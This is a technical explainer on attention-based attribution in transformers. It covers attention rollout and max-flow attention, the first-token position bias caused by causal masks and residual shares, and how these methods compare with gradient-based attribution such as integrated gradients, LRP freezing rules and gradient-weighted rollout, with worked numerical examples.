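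| Layers | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61, 28, 11 | 32, 24, 44 | 7, 6, 87 |
| 12 | 100, 0, 0 | 94, 5, 1 | 36, 21, 44 |
| 32 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 72, 17, 11 |

Extra layers move credit to the first token, while a larger residual share keeps it on the last token. When these effects roughly balance, the tokens at both ends score higher than those in the middle.

Credit also moves toward the first position in longer texts. A uniform attention step halves credit's average distance from that position, so a layer with residual share $r$ multiplies the distance by $(1+r)/2$. If credit starts at position 1,000 and passes through 32 layers, it ends on average at position 1.1 with $r = 0.5$ and at about position 194 with $r = 0.9$.

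Trained models do not attend uniformly, but many attend heavily to the first token, and this attention sink speeds up the drift of scores toward it. In a language model examined in *From Attention to Activation* (2024), the first token received the most attention in 53% of cases, counting each head at each attending position as one case.

### Correcting for position

Abnar and Zuidema analyzed only encoders without a causal mask, but they warned that in a decoder both rollout and max-flow attention would be biased toward the initial tokens. They recommended first normalizing by the receptive field of attention, meaning the set of positions that each position can attend to, but gave no formula.

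One simple possible correction is to divide each token's score by the score it would get under uniform attention with the same mask, depth and $r$. In the three-token example with $r = 0.5$, dividing (0.1975, 0.3525, 0.45) by (0.319, 0.236, 0.444) gives about 0.62, 1.49 and 1.01. The second token now ranks first, with about 1.5 times the score that the mask and the residual path alone would give it. It also ranks first at $r = 0$ and $r = 0.9$, with ratios of 1.48 and 1.50, so in this example the top token no longer depends on $r$. The correction is less useful in a deep model. With 32 layers and $r = 0.5$, every token but the first has a uniform score close to zero, so its ratio is one tiny number divided by another.

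Metzger and colleagues, who extended max-flow attention to decoders, did set out to correct for position. They required that if every attention weight had the same value $c$, every token should score $c$. Their remedy was to divide the maximum flow between token $m$ and the position that predicts token $n$ by

$$1 + (O - (n - m)) - m ,$$

where $O$ is the number of tokens in the sequence. But $m$ cancels, which leaves $1 + O - n$. This divisor is the same for every input token, so it rescales all the scores for one prediction together and cannot change their order.

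It also doesn't meet their own requirement. In a network with at least two layers where every edge has capacity $c$, $n - m$ edges lead from token $m$ to positions that can still reach the target. The maximum flow is therefore $(n-m)c$, which is largest for the earliest token, so the divisor would have to be $n - m$.

Metzger and colleagues found that the first token contributed most to the flow whatever the input was, both in GPT-2 and in DialogPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations. They suggested that overattending to the first token might help DialogPT because many Reddit conversations are very short. That may be part of the explanation, but the causal mask also raises the first token's contribution, regardless of the training data.

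Most newer methods do not address this problem. The software that Azarkhalili and Libbrecht released for their max-flow method handles only encoders, where the problem does not arise. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) adds a vision-aware normalization to rollout in models that combine images and text. Part of this normalization gives more weight to heads that attend strongly to image tokens, which addresses noisy heads but not the drift with depth.

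### The collapse theorem

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the drift has no stopping point short of the first token. Their theorem covers networks in which each layer has one head and a causal mask, and computes

$$X^{(t+1)} = A^{(t)} X^{(t)} W_V^{(t)} .$$

The model has no residual path, normalization or feed-forward block, and its basic version has no positional encoding (the signal that encodes each token's position). The theorem makes two further assumptions about the learned matrices. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector.

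- The norms of the query and key matrices stay below one constant in every layer.
- The norm of the product of the value matrices, from the first layer up to any later one, also stays below a constant.

Under these conditions, the first token's share of the credit at every position tends to 1 as the number of layers grows. For constants $C$ and $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, the share of any later token $j$ after layer $t$ is at most

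$$C\left(1 - (j-1)\epsilon\right)^t .$$

The reason is fairly simple. The two assumptions keep the scores that enter softmax within a fixed range, so every permitted attention weight is at least some $\epsilon > 0$. Let $q_t$ be the largest share of credit that any position has outside the first token after $t$ layers. In the next layer, each position puts at least $\epsilon$ of its weight on the first position, whose credit belongs entirely to the first token. The rest of its weight falls on positions with at most $q_t$ outside the first token. So

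$$q_{t+1} \le (1-\epsilon)\, q_t ,$$

and $q_t$ shrinks to zero.

Since the weights in a row sum to 1, $\epsilon$ can't be larger than one over the number of tokens. For 1,000 tokens and 80 layers, this argument guarantees only that about 8% of the credit has reached the first token. The theorem gives the distribution of credit only in the limit, so the distribution in a finite model has to be computed or measured.

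Wu and colleagues also showed that a sliding-window mask, which lets each position attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, slows the collapse but does not prevent it. If every position can instead attend to all of the first $K$ tokens, the credit converges on that whole prefix, and each of its tokens keeps a share.

Positional encodings work against the drift. ALiBi, a common scheme, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. For a penalty of $m$ per token, Wu and colleagues show that the credit for a token $x$ positions back is of the order of

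$$\binom{t+x}{x} e^{-mx} .$$

The exponential factor is the penalty, and the binomial coefficient counts the paths to a token, which are more numerous at greater distances. Their product peaks at about $x = t/(e^m - 1)$. With $m = 0.8$, as in the paper's experiments, the peak is about 8 tokens back at $t = 10$ and moves further back as layers are added. Rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, also favors nearby tokens, but its effect is much weaker than ALiBi's in the paper's analysis.

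The drift partly reflects how models behave. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find the label of a matching item in a short list, with the match equally likely at every position. When they tested the networks on lists that contained the same item twice with different labels, deeper networks favored the earlier position more strongly, with every positional encoding tried. If a model relies on its earliest tokens, an attribution should show it, but rollout with a fixed $r$ may greatly exaggerate the reliance.

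### Three drifts and total mixing

Trained language models do not collapse onto the first token, even with 80 layers. Herasimchyk and colleagues try to explain this by restoring the residual path to the theory, with a separate attention share $\lambda_l = 1 - r_l$ for each layer.

Their results for a finite number of layers assume that earlier positions lean at least as much toward the start of the text as later ones do. Stated exactly, for any $k$, the total weight on the first $k$ tokens never rises from one position to the next. Uniform causal attention satisfies this, since position $i$ puts $k/i$ of its weight on the first $k$ tokens. Three drifts then follow for the last position:

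- **The causal mask favors early tokens.** Adding a layer never reduces the combined share of the first $k$ tokens.
- **The residual path favors recent tokens.** Raising the residual share in any layer never increases the combined share of the first $k$ tokens.
- **Positional encodings can favor recent tokens.** If an encoding raises the scores of nearer tokens relative to more distant ones, as ALiBi does, it never increases the share of the first $k$ tokens either.

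The assumption almost always holds for the paper's averaged matrices. With ALiBi, at most one in a million combinations of two positions and a prefix length violated it. With RoPE, 0.42% did, by very small amounts. But a single text can violate it badly. For example, if position 2 attends only to itself and position 3 attends only to token 1, the later position puts more weight on the start. The three drifts therefore describe a model's average tendency, which individual texts may not follow.

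In the models studied, the drifts combine into profiles with high credit at both ends and less in the middle. Herasimchyk and colleagues show that this shape is not inevitable by constructing a matrix that meets their assumption but gives the middle token about 84% of the credit.

For infinite depth, they prove that the outcome depends on total mixing, the sum of the attention shares $\lambda_l$ over all layers. They keep Wu and colleagues' bound on the query and key matrices and add two conditions. The amounts by which the value matrices' norms exceed 1, each multiplied by its layer's attention share, must have a finite sum, and any positional penalties must stay within a fixed range. Then:

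- If total mixing is finite, every position keeps a positive share of credit for its own token, however many layers follow, so there is no collapse.
- If total mixing is infinite, the first token's share tends to 1 at every position. The share of a later token $j$ is at most $\exp\left(-(j-1)\,\epsilon \sum_l \lambda_l\right)$.

Any constant residual share below 1 therefore eventually leads to collapse. Even $r = 0.99$ only delays it, because each layer still adds 0.01 to the total attention share. Attention shares that shrink as $1/l$ also lead to collapse, because their sum grows very slowly but without limit. Shares that shrink as $1/l^2$ do not cause collapse, because their sum never exceeds 1.65.

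Real models have finitely many layers, and the theorem does not establish which side of this divide a trained model would fall on if it were extended indefinitely. But total mixing is also a useful guide at finite depth. In the table of uniform attention above, two layers at $r = 0.5$ have total mixing of 1.0, and twelve layers at $r = 0.9$ have total mixing of 1.2. Their scores are almost the same, at (32, 24, 44) and (36, 21, 44).

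### Measuring each layer's share

Earlier norm-based measurements in BERT had already put the share taken in from other positions far below rollout's one half. Herasimchyk and colleagues measure a single attention share for each layer, using the sizes of the two things that the layer adds together:

$$\lambda_l = \frac{\|X^{(l)}\| + \|\mathrm{Attn}\| - \|X^{(l-1)}\|}{2\,\|X^{(l)}\|} .$$

Here $X^{(l-1)}$ is the residual stream at all positions before the attention block, $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the block's output, and $X^{(l)}$ is their sum. The size of each is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

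The formula is a Shapley calculation with two players, the residual stream and the attention block. If attention is added first, it contributes its own norm, $\|\mathrm{Attn}\|$. If it is added second, it contributes the change in norm it causes, $\|X^{(l)}\| - \|X^{(l-1)}\|$. The formula averages these two amounts and divides by the norm of the output, $\|X^{(l)}\|$. The triangle inequality keeps the resulting share between 0 and 1.

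Suppose the stream has size 10 and attention adds a vector of size 2. If both point in the same direction, the sum has size 12 and attention's share is $4/24$, or 17%. If they are at right angles, the sum has size 10.2 and the share is 11%. If they point in opposite directions, the sum has size 8 and the share is zero. The last case shows a weakness of the formula, because an update that erases part of the stream changes the vectors but gets no share.

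The same formula suggests why a constant share fits deep models poorly. The stream accumulates what earlier layers wrote, so an update of a given size tends to make up a smaller share of it in later layers. Suppose the stream starts at size 1 and each of 32 attention blocks adds an update of size 1 at right angles to it. Leaving out the feed-forward blocks, the update's share falls from 50% in the first layer to about 9% in the last, and total mixing is about 5.4, compared with 16 when $r = 0.5$ in every layer.

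### Thirty comparisons with measured influence

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested the theory on ten pretrained language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and 28 to 80 layers. Five use ALiBi (from the Falcon, MPT and BLOOM families) and five use RoPE in all or some of their layers (four Qwen models and SmolLM3). They ran each model on 256-token texts from three collections, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Wikipedia, for a total of 30 settings.

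For each setting they compared two profiles over the 256 positions. The first was the last row of a rollout matrix. The second was the measured influence of each position, which is the size of the gradient of the predicted next token's probability with respect to the embedding at that position, averaged over many texts. They measured disagreement as the average distance credit would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. A value of 0 means the profiles are identical, and 1 means all the credit is at the wrong end.

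This test used different attention matrices from the head-averaged weights of ordinary rollout. For the ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues set the content-dependent part of the attention scores to zero, leaving only the mask and the distance penalties, and then averaged the heads. They could not do this for the RoPE models, because RoPE rotates the content vectors themselves, so they used a score similar to ALTI's, which takes the heads' outputs into account, and averaged it over the texts. The figures for $r = 0.5$ therefore show the fixed share's effect on these matrices, and plain rollout might do somewhat better or worse.

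| Test | No residual path | $r = 0.5$ | Measured shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, 256 tokens, mean of 30 settings | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Token blank-out, 256 tokens, mean of ten models | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Gradients, 2,048 tokens, range for ALiBi models | 0.45–0.82 | 0.15–0.49 | 0.07–0.16 |
| Gradients, 2,048 tokens, range for RoPE models | 0.67–0.76 | 0.55–0.74 | 0.04–0.12 |

The measured shares gave the closest profile in all 30 settings, with distances between 0.02 and 0.19. In the four models with 48 layers or more, rollout's standard setting of $r = 0.5$ gave the same distance to two decimal places as no residual path on all three collections. Even with $r = 0.5$, credit in these models passes through an average of at least 24 attention steps, by which point nearly all of it has reached the start of a 256-token text, as it does without a residual path.

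Herasimchyk and colleagues also checked the scores without gradients, using token blank-out. They set one token's embedding to zero at a time and recorded the change in the score of the word the model had originally predicted. The ranking of the three versions stayed the same for every model, although the profile with measured shares was off by as much as 0.20, for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The gradient and blank-out measures differed from each other by 0.06 on average, so some of the remaining distance may reflect uncertainty in how influence is measured.

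The advantage is smaller in part of the long-text test. On Wikipedia texts of 2,048 tokens, $r = 0.5$ came within 0.01 to 0.06 of the measured shares for the three ALiBi models with 30 to 36 layers. A likely reason is that ALiBi keeps most attention steps short. Fifteen to eighteen such steps carry credit across much of a 256-token text, but not to the start of a 2,048-token text. How badly a fixed share misplaces credit thus depends on text length and positional encoding type as well as depth.

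The formula used to measure the share also matters. Herasimchyk and colleagues tried a simpler one, which divides the size of attention's output by the sum of the two sizes. In the example with sizes 10 and 2, it gives 17% whatever the directions. On FineWeb-Edu, its mean distance was 0.24, against 0.10 for the Shapley formula. It did worse than the Shapley formula for all five RoPE models but better for three of the five ALiBi models. On average, both formulas did far better than a constant share of one half.

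### Changing the share inside the model

A matching profile could still be a coincidence, so Herasimchyk and colleagues also multiplied the output of every attention block by 0.8 or 1.2 in six of the models, leaving the residual path unchanged. They used measurements on each unmodified model to predict how the combined influence of the first 26 tokens, and of the last 26, would change. All 24 predictions had the right sign, though four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

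The predicted sizes of the shifts were less accurate. When Herasimchyk and colleagues weakened attention in the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, the theory predicted that the last 26 tokens would gain 8.4 percentage points of influence, but the actual gain was 2.3. In SmolLM3, the predicted gain was 9.6 points and the actual gain was 0.9. They point out that the intervention also alters later vectors and attention weights, which the prediction holds fixed. The experiment supports the claim that the balance between attention and the residual path shifts influence between the two ends of a text, but rollout does not reliably estimate the size of that shift.

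### Averaging over a corpus before multiplying

The natural way to get one profile for a whole collection is to compute a rollout matrix for each text and average the results. Herasimchyk and colleagues instead averaged each layer's attention matrix and attention share over the collection, then multiplied the layers together once. This takes much less computation, but in general it gives a different answer.

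Suppose a two-layer network has no residual share, and its attention follows one pattern in half the texts in a collection and another in the rest. In the first half, the last of three positions attends to position 2 in the upper layer and to itself in the lower layer, while position 2 attends to token 1 in the lower layer, so token 1 gets all the credit. In the other half, every position attends only to itself, so token 3 gets all the credit. Averaging the two results gives (0.5, 0, 0.5). Averaging the matrices first gives (0, 0.5, 0.5) for the last position's upper row and (0.5, 0.5, 0) for position 2's lower row, and the product is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). Token 2 now gets a quarter of the credit, although it got none in either kind of text. The error is 0.125 by the distance measure above.

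In the ten language models, the error was never more than 0.0065. Most of it came from multiplying averages across layers. Averaging the share and the matrix separately within a layer added at most about 0.001. For the ALiBi models, the total stayed below 0.0004, which is unsurprising because their matrices don't depend on content and only the shares vary between texts. The RoPE results are more informative, and there the error was still small compared with the distances between predicted and measured profiles.

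This supports using the shortcut for profiles over positions. In a large collection, position 40 holds different words in different texts, so errors like the one in the example can largely cancel out. It does not justify explaining one text with matrices averaged over others.

### From average profiles to single predictions

The same caution applies to the study as a whole, because an ALiBi model's predicted profile is identical for every text of the same length. Position 40 gets the same credit whether the word there is "not" or "the", so the profile can't show which word decided a prediction. The match with measured influence shows that rollout with measured shares captures how much a model tends to rely on the beginning, middle and end of its input, which standard rollout gets wrong in deep causal models.

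The prediction uses attention shares from trained models, so the match does not show that position bias comes from the architecture alone. Wu and colleagues found that data also plays a separate role, since their small networks did worst on answers in the middle only when the training examples favored both ends. Herasimchyk and colleagues regard their profiles as consistent with "lost in the middle", the difficulty large models have using information from the middle of a long text, but they did not test whether the profiles predict failures on actual tasks.

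Explaining a single prediction would require measured shares from that text, along with its attention weights or, better, its contributions. In Modarressi and colleagues' comparison on BERT, a measured share corrected part of rollout's error on SST-2, but replacing the attention weights as well brought a larger gain.

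## How does attention flow differ from gradient-based attribution?

Measuring the residual share would still leave rollout without a target, since nothing in the calculation depends on which output the reader wants explained. Gradient-based attribution starts from that output. It takes one number that the model computes, such as a classifier's score for "positive" or a language model's score for a particular next word, and differentiates it with respect to the input vectors. Call the number $f$ and the input vector of token $j$ $x_j$. Three scores are common:

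- The gradient score is the length of $\partial f / \partial x_j$.
- Gradient × input is the dot product $x_j \cdot \partial f / \partial x_j$, which can be negative. If $f$ is linear, it is exactly what the token adds to the output.
- Integrated gradients start from a baseline input $x'$, often a blank one, and move in a straight line to the real input. The score averages the gradient along the way and takes its dot product with the total change in the token's vector:

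$$(x_j - x'_j) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\, dt .$$

For $f(u) = u^2$ at $u = 3$ with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 6, gradient times input is 18, and the integrated gradient is 9. Only the integrated gradient equals the change in output between the baseline and the input. Integrated gradients always have this property when summed over all tokens.

### Two terms in the derivative of a head

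Take a single head, $y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} M x_j$, and change the vector at position $j$ by a small amount $dx_j$. The head now copies a slightly different vector. It also attends differently, because the key at $j$ has changed and so has the score $s_{ij}$ that enters softmax. Raising that score by $ds_{ij}$ raises the weight $a_{ij}$ by $a_{ij}(1 - a_{ij})\,ds_{ij}$ and lowers every other weight $a_{ik}$ by $a_{ik}a_{ij}\,ds_{ij}$. Adding up the effects gives

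$$dy_i = \underbrace{a_{ij}\, M\, dx_j}_{\text{value term}} + \underbrace{a_{ij}\,(M x_j - y_i)\, ds_{ij}}_{\text{pattern term}} .$$

(If $j = i$, the query changes too, which shifts every score in the row and adds to the pattern term.)

More attention to $j$ moves the head's output toward $M x_j$, so the pattern term is large only when $M x_j$ differs from the current output. In the earlier example, the head puts weight 0.5 on each of the numbers 1 and 3, so its output is 2 and both value terms are 0.5. The pattern terms are $0.5(1 - 2) = -0.5$ and $0.5(3 - 2) = 0.5$. Adding the value and pattern terms gives full derivatives of 0 and 1.

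Lopardo and colleagues derived these two terms for a text classifier with one attention layer, several heads and no residual path. The gradient of the classifier's output is the average of these terms over the heads, multiplied by the weights of the final linear layer. Both terms contain the attention weight, so gradients and attention should correlate somewhat in such a model, but the researchers caution that this need not hold in deeper models.

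They also derived an approximate formula for LIME, a method that replaces random words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For long documents without repeated words, LIME's score for the word at position $j$ is approximately

$$\frac{3}{2K} \sum_{h=1}^{K} w^h \cdot \big(a^h_j v^h_j - \tilde a^h_j \tilde v^h_j\big) ,$$

where $K$ is the number of heads, $w^h$ holds the final layer's weights for head $h$, and $v^h_j$ is the word's value vector. The tildes mark the attention and value that the placeholder would have at the same position. Apart from the constant, this is what the word contributes through the value path minus what the placeholder would contribute. An explanation from attention weights alone keeps only $a^h_j$. In one of the paper's examples, the mean and the maximum over heads both ranked "popular" as the most important word in a review, which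 none of the gradient methods or LIME did.

The formula has no separate term for the attention pattern, which is unsurprising because its assumptions bound the ratio between any two words' attention weights. In a long document, every weight is therefore small, and removing one word hardly changes the others. The theorem doesn't cover heads that concentrate their attention on a single word, where changes in the attention pattern matter most.

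### The same paths without a target

Rollout keeps a simplified version of the value term. To see this, take two layers with one head each, a residual path, and no normalization or feed-forward blocks. Let the output be $f = w_c \cdot x_i^{(2)}$, where $w_c$ is the classifier's weight vector for class $c$. With attention frozen, gradient × input gives token $j$ the score

$$[i=j]\, w_c \cdot x_j + a^{(1)}_{ij}\, w_c \cdot M^{(1)} x_j + a^{(2)}_{ij}\, w_c \cdot M^{(2)} x_j + \sum_k a^{(2)}_{ik} a^{(1)}_{kj}\, w_c \cdot M^{(2)} M^{(1)} x_j .$$

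Rollout sums the same paths with the same attention weights, but replaces each dot product with a constant: $r^2$ for the direct path, $r(1-r)$ for a path with one attention step and $(1-r)^2$ for a path with two. At $r = 0.5$, all the constants are 1/4. The dot products contain the value-output maps, the token's content and the class, so rollout leaves out all three.

Without $w_c$, the map is the same for every class. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf) illustrates this with photographs of two animals, such as an elephant and a zebra. Rollout highlights the same regions whichever animal the user asks about. Attention flow also gives the same map for every class, because it too uses only the attention weights.

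However, a map computed from a class score may not be specific to that class. Chefer and colleagues observe that integrated gradients and several other gradient methods produce similar maps for different classes. One likely reason is that some regions of an image strongly affect the scores of many classes, and an attribution score that ignores sign, such as the length of a gradient, doesn't show whether a region raises or lowers a class score.

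### Conservation and the freezing rule

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proposed the frozen score above as an attribution method in its own right, because ordinary gradient × input scores in transformers don't generally sum to the output being explained.

The test is conservation, which requires the tokens' scores to add up to the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the framework Ali and colleagues use, applies this test at every step, so each component must pass all the relevance it receives from above to the components below. Gradient × input satisfies conservation for linear layers without bias terms, but not for attention heads. In the example with the numbers 1 and 3, the full derivatives 0 and 1 give scores of 0 and 3, which add up to 3, although the head's output is 2. The frozen derivatives give scores of 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to 2.

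In general, the pattern term causes the discrepancy. Ali and colleagues show, under an assumption that centers the scores and vectors, that the relevance below a head exceeds the relevance above it by

$$2 \sum_i \mathrm{Cov}_i\big(s_{ij},\, M x_j\big) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i} ,$$

where the covariance at position $i$ weights each token $j$ by $a_{ij}$. The factor 2 appears because a score is a product of a query and a key, and the excess arises once through each. The covariance is unlikely to be zero, since the scores are themselves computed from the vectors $x_j$. Some heads therefore get too much of the explanation and others too little.

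Layer normalization breaks conservation more severely. If $\epsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero, the total relevance below a normalization step is

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

times the total above it. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and a variance of 1, about 0.001% is left. This happens because normalization cancels any change in a vector's overall size. Gradient × input measures the effect of scaling the input, and scaling has almost no effect here. Individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancel, so nobody can read them as shares of the output.

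The remedy is to treat the attention weights and the normalization's divisor as constants and compute gradient × input as usual. In code, this takes a few calls that stop gradients from passing through those two quantities. The method is no slower than ordinary gradient × input. Ali and colleagues checked two models, and in both the scores added up to nearly the model's output. They attribute the small gaps mainly to bias terms. For a model trained on images of digits, the sums from ordinary gradient × input were almost anticorrelated with the output.

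The freezing rule is the closest link between the two families. Like rollout, it moves credit back along frozen attention weights, but it also takes into account the vectors, their signs and a target. DecompX, described earlier, tracks contributions in a similar way but works forward through the network and keeps a vector for every pair of positions, while the freezing rule works backward from one output at a time.

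### Results against rollout and max-flow attention

Ali and colleagues compared the methods on nine datasets with two tests. The first starts with a text made of unknown-word markers, restores the original tokens from the highest score to the lowest, and records the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. The second starts with the full text, removes the tokens with the smallest absolute scores first, and measures the squared change in the output, so a smaller change is better. Max-flow attention was too slow for most of the datasets, so the table shows only the two with max-flow results: SST-2, the film-review sentences, and BACE, a collection of molecules that may block a certain enzyme.

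| Method | SST-2, restoring (higher is better) | SST-2, removing (lower is better) | BACE, restoring | BACE, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 3.97 | 0.624 | 1.95 |
| Last layer's attention | 0.712 | 2.56 | 0.620 | 1.99 |
| Max-flow attention | 0.711 | 2.52 | 0.637 | 1.87 |
| Rollout | 0.713 | 2.43 | 0.653 | 1.77 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 2.10 | 0.646 | 2.06 |
| Only attention frozen | 0.855 | 2.02 | 0.645 | 2.08 |
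| Only normalization frozen | 0.907 | 1.78 | 0.702 | 1.65 |
| Both frozen | 0.908 | 1.56 | 0.707 | 1.61 |

Freezing both attention and layer normalization gave the best result on all nine datasets in both tests, but most of the improvement came from freezing normalization. Freezing attention alone made little difference, and on IMDB it lowered the restoring score from 0.920 to 0.911. The experiment is strong evidence against using plain gradients through layer normalization, but rather weak evidence against keeping the pattern term.

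The restoring test arguably favors signed, class-specific scores, as the masking test of DecompX did. The removing test uses absolute scores and is fairer in this respect. Rollout did better there, beating ordinary gradient × input on four of the nine datasets, but it never beat the version with both components frozen. It also did poorly on the digit images, which the model received as graphs of small image regions. Its restoring score was 0.358, barely above the 0.324 for a random order, while the last layer's attention alone reached 0.862, so multiplying the layers together had lost information that the last layer contained.

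Signed scores can also show which words move a prediction toward one class or the other. Ali and colleagues explained the difference between the positive and negative outputs of DistilBERT, trained on SST-2, and ranked the names in the reviews by their scores. The names "lee", "barry" and "coen" moved the output most strongly toward positive, while names such as "chan" and "castro" moved it toward negative.

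### Putting gradients into the recursion

Other researchers kept rollout's recursion and changed the matrices. The simplest version comes from Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, published in 2021. It has four steps:

1. Choose an output $f$, run the model forward and backward, and record the gradient of $f$ with respect to every attention weight.
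2. Multiply each weight by its gradient and replace negative results with zero.
3. Average the results over the heads of each layer.
4. Add the identity matrix to each layer's average, multiply the layers together, and read off the row for CLS.

The block equation shows what the second step computes. The head's output is linear in its attention weights, so

$$a^h_{ij}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a^h_{ij}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i} \cdot \big(a^h_{ij}\, M^h x_j\big) .$$

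The right-hand side is the vector that the head writes at $i$ from $j$, projected onto the direction that increases the chosen output. A head that writes very little now contributes almost nothing to the attribution, as does an attention sink with a short value vector. Averaging over heads is then much less harmful, because each entry already reflects how strongly its head writes and whether that increases the chosen output.

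Their first method, from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, differs mainly in the second step, where it multiplies the gradient by each attention weight's LRP relevance score instead of the weight itself. Computing these scores requires a special backward rule for every component of the network, plus a correction that keeps total relevance constant at residual connections and matrix products. The second paper found the LRP scores unnecessary. When the researchers masked ImageNet pixels from most to least relevant, the area under ViT-B/16's accuracy curve (lower is better) was 17.0 for the first method and 17.3 for the second, compared with 20.1 for rollout and 24.0 for the last layer's attention.

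Rollout was thus not far behind on photographs with one dominant object, but the gap was much wider for LXMERT, which answers questions about images. Removing the question's words in order of relevance gave areas of 39.3 for rollout and about 21.6 for both gradient-weighted methods. The second method also has rules for cross-attention, where tokens of one kind, such as words, attend to tokens of another, such as image regions.

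| Assumption in rollout | Freezing rule | Gradient-weighted rollout (both versions) |
|---|---|---|
| All heads count equally | Removed | Removed |
| Heads copy vectors unchanged | Removed | Removed within a layer, but only one number per pair of positions passes to the next |
| Fixed residual share | Removed | Replaced by a weight of 1 for the residual path, while gradients set the size of the attention part |
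| No normalization or feed-forward block | Removed | Enters only through the gradients |
| Attention weights stay constant | Kept | Kept in the recursion, removed in the gradients |
| No particular output | Removed | Removed |
| No negative scores | Removed | Kept |

The gradients in this method pass through the softmax of later layers, so in the "Ada Byron met Ada" example, the gradient at the position of "Byron" includes that position's effect on where the induction head attends. This gives the first "Ada" some credit for making the match possible, which the freezing rule cannot do.

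The recursion, however, counts the later layers twice. The gradient for a weight in layer 1 already includes the effect of everything between layer 1 and the output, but the method also multiplies it by the later layers' matrices. As a result, rescaling the output can change the ranking of tokens. Suppose token A gets a value of 0.3 through one attention step, and token B gets $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ through two. Halving the classifier's scores halves every gradient without changing which class wins. A then has 0.15 and B has $0.45 \times 0.25 \approx 0.11$, so A now ranks above B.

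When the gradients are small, the product over layers is close to the identity plus the sum of the layers' matrices, and paths with several attention steps hardly count. A result in the first paper fits this. Using only the block nearest the output, without multiplying across layers, raised the masking score on ImageNet only from 17.0 to 18.0, which is still better than rollout. Chefer and colleagues conclude that most of the advantage comes from combining relevance with gradients, and the part inherited from rollout seems to contribute relatively little.

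### The cost of keeping only positive values

Replacing negative values with zero keeps the scores easy to read, but it removes evidence against the class and can also remove evidence for it. A token that weakens a signal against the class helps the class, but its path runs through a negative entry in a later layer, so setting that entry to zero removes the token's contribution along that path.

Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, tried two alternatives in the second method. Using the gradients' absolute values produced maps that separated objects from the background but did not distinguish between classes. Keeping the signs worked well on images with two kinds of animal, where the target animal got positive scores and the other got negative ones. On images with only one object, the signed maps covered it poorly. They attribute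 this to the absence of a clear competitor, which leaves the gradient for one class reflecting its contrast with hundreds of others that rely on the same region. They got better maps by supplying a second class and explaining the difference between the two class scores. A gradient explains only the number it is computed from, and a single class score may not express what the user wants to know.

Generalized Attention Flow (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) makes a similar change to max-flow attention. Its "information tensor" holds one number for each pair of positions in each layer, and these numbers can combine attention weights with their gradients. They serve as edge capacities in a network with one node for every token at every depth, plus two extra nodes where flow enters and leaves. With 50 tokens and 12 layers, the network has $50 \times 13 + 2 = 652$ nodes. An optimizer finds the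 maximum flow, and a token's score is the flow through its input node.

Including gradients in the edge capacities makes attention flow depend on the class being explained and allows heads to have different weights. The flow along each edge is still a single non-negative number, so positive and negative contributions cannot cancel as they pass through the layers.

### Does following the attention pattern help?

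*XAI for Transformers* did not settle how useful the pattern term is. More recently, *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) developed a family of LRP-type methods for ViT-B/16. Its method freezes attention and normalization and passes relevance back only through the value path. On ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, it scored 0.711 for localization, which measures how much of the attribution falls inside the outline. Sending the full gradient through the attention block instead lowered the score to 0.624.

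This favors freezing, but the pattern term may account for only part of the drop, because the researchers had chosen the other settings to suit localization with the value path. The full gradient also replaces their rule for dividing relevance between positive and negative contributions, which may explain some of the drop.

The result is the opposite for faithfulness. The researchers removed pixels in order of relevance and measured the area under the output curve over the first 20% of removals, where lower is better. AttnLRP, which also propagates relevance through the softmax and the product of queries and keys, scored 6.43. The value-only method scored 7.48, or 6.78 with settings chosen for faithfulness. The two methods of Chefer and colleagues scored about 7.6, and the plain gradient scored 8.08. AttnLRP also differs from the value-only method in other rules, so its lead doesn't prove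 that the attention pattern matters, but it does show that including the pattern need not make an attribution less faithful. *Playing the Network Backward* cautions that a network may rely on evidence outside the object, which a map confined to the object's outline will miss.

Freezing is also central to Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how a language model arrives at an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes how to build them. The researchers first replace the model's feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce those blocks' outputs using features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they then hold the attention weights and normalization divisors fixed. Each feature then has a linear effect on the features it feeds, and the graph records how much each feature contributes to other features and to the output.

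Linearity makes "contribution" well defined, but it has a known drawback. According to another article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, features at different positions can influence each other only through attention. The graphs treat attention as given, so they omit the computation that determined where each head attended. Rollout and DecompX have the same gap.

### Saturation, noise and locality

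Full gradients include the pattern, but they have other weaknesses, such as saturation. Suppose $f(u)$ equals $u$ up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything larger. At $u = 3$ the gradient is zero, so gradient × input is also zero, even though removing the input would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients average the gradient along the path from a baseline of 0 to the input. The gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterwards, so its average is 1/3 and the score is $3 \times 1/3 = 1$, which equals the drop in output.

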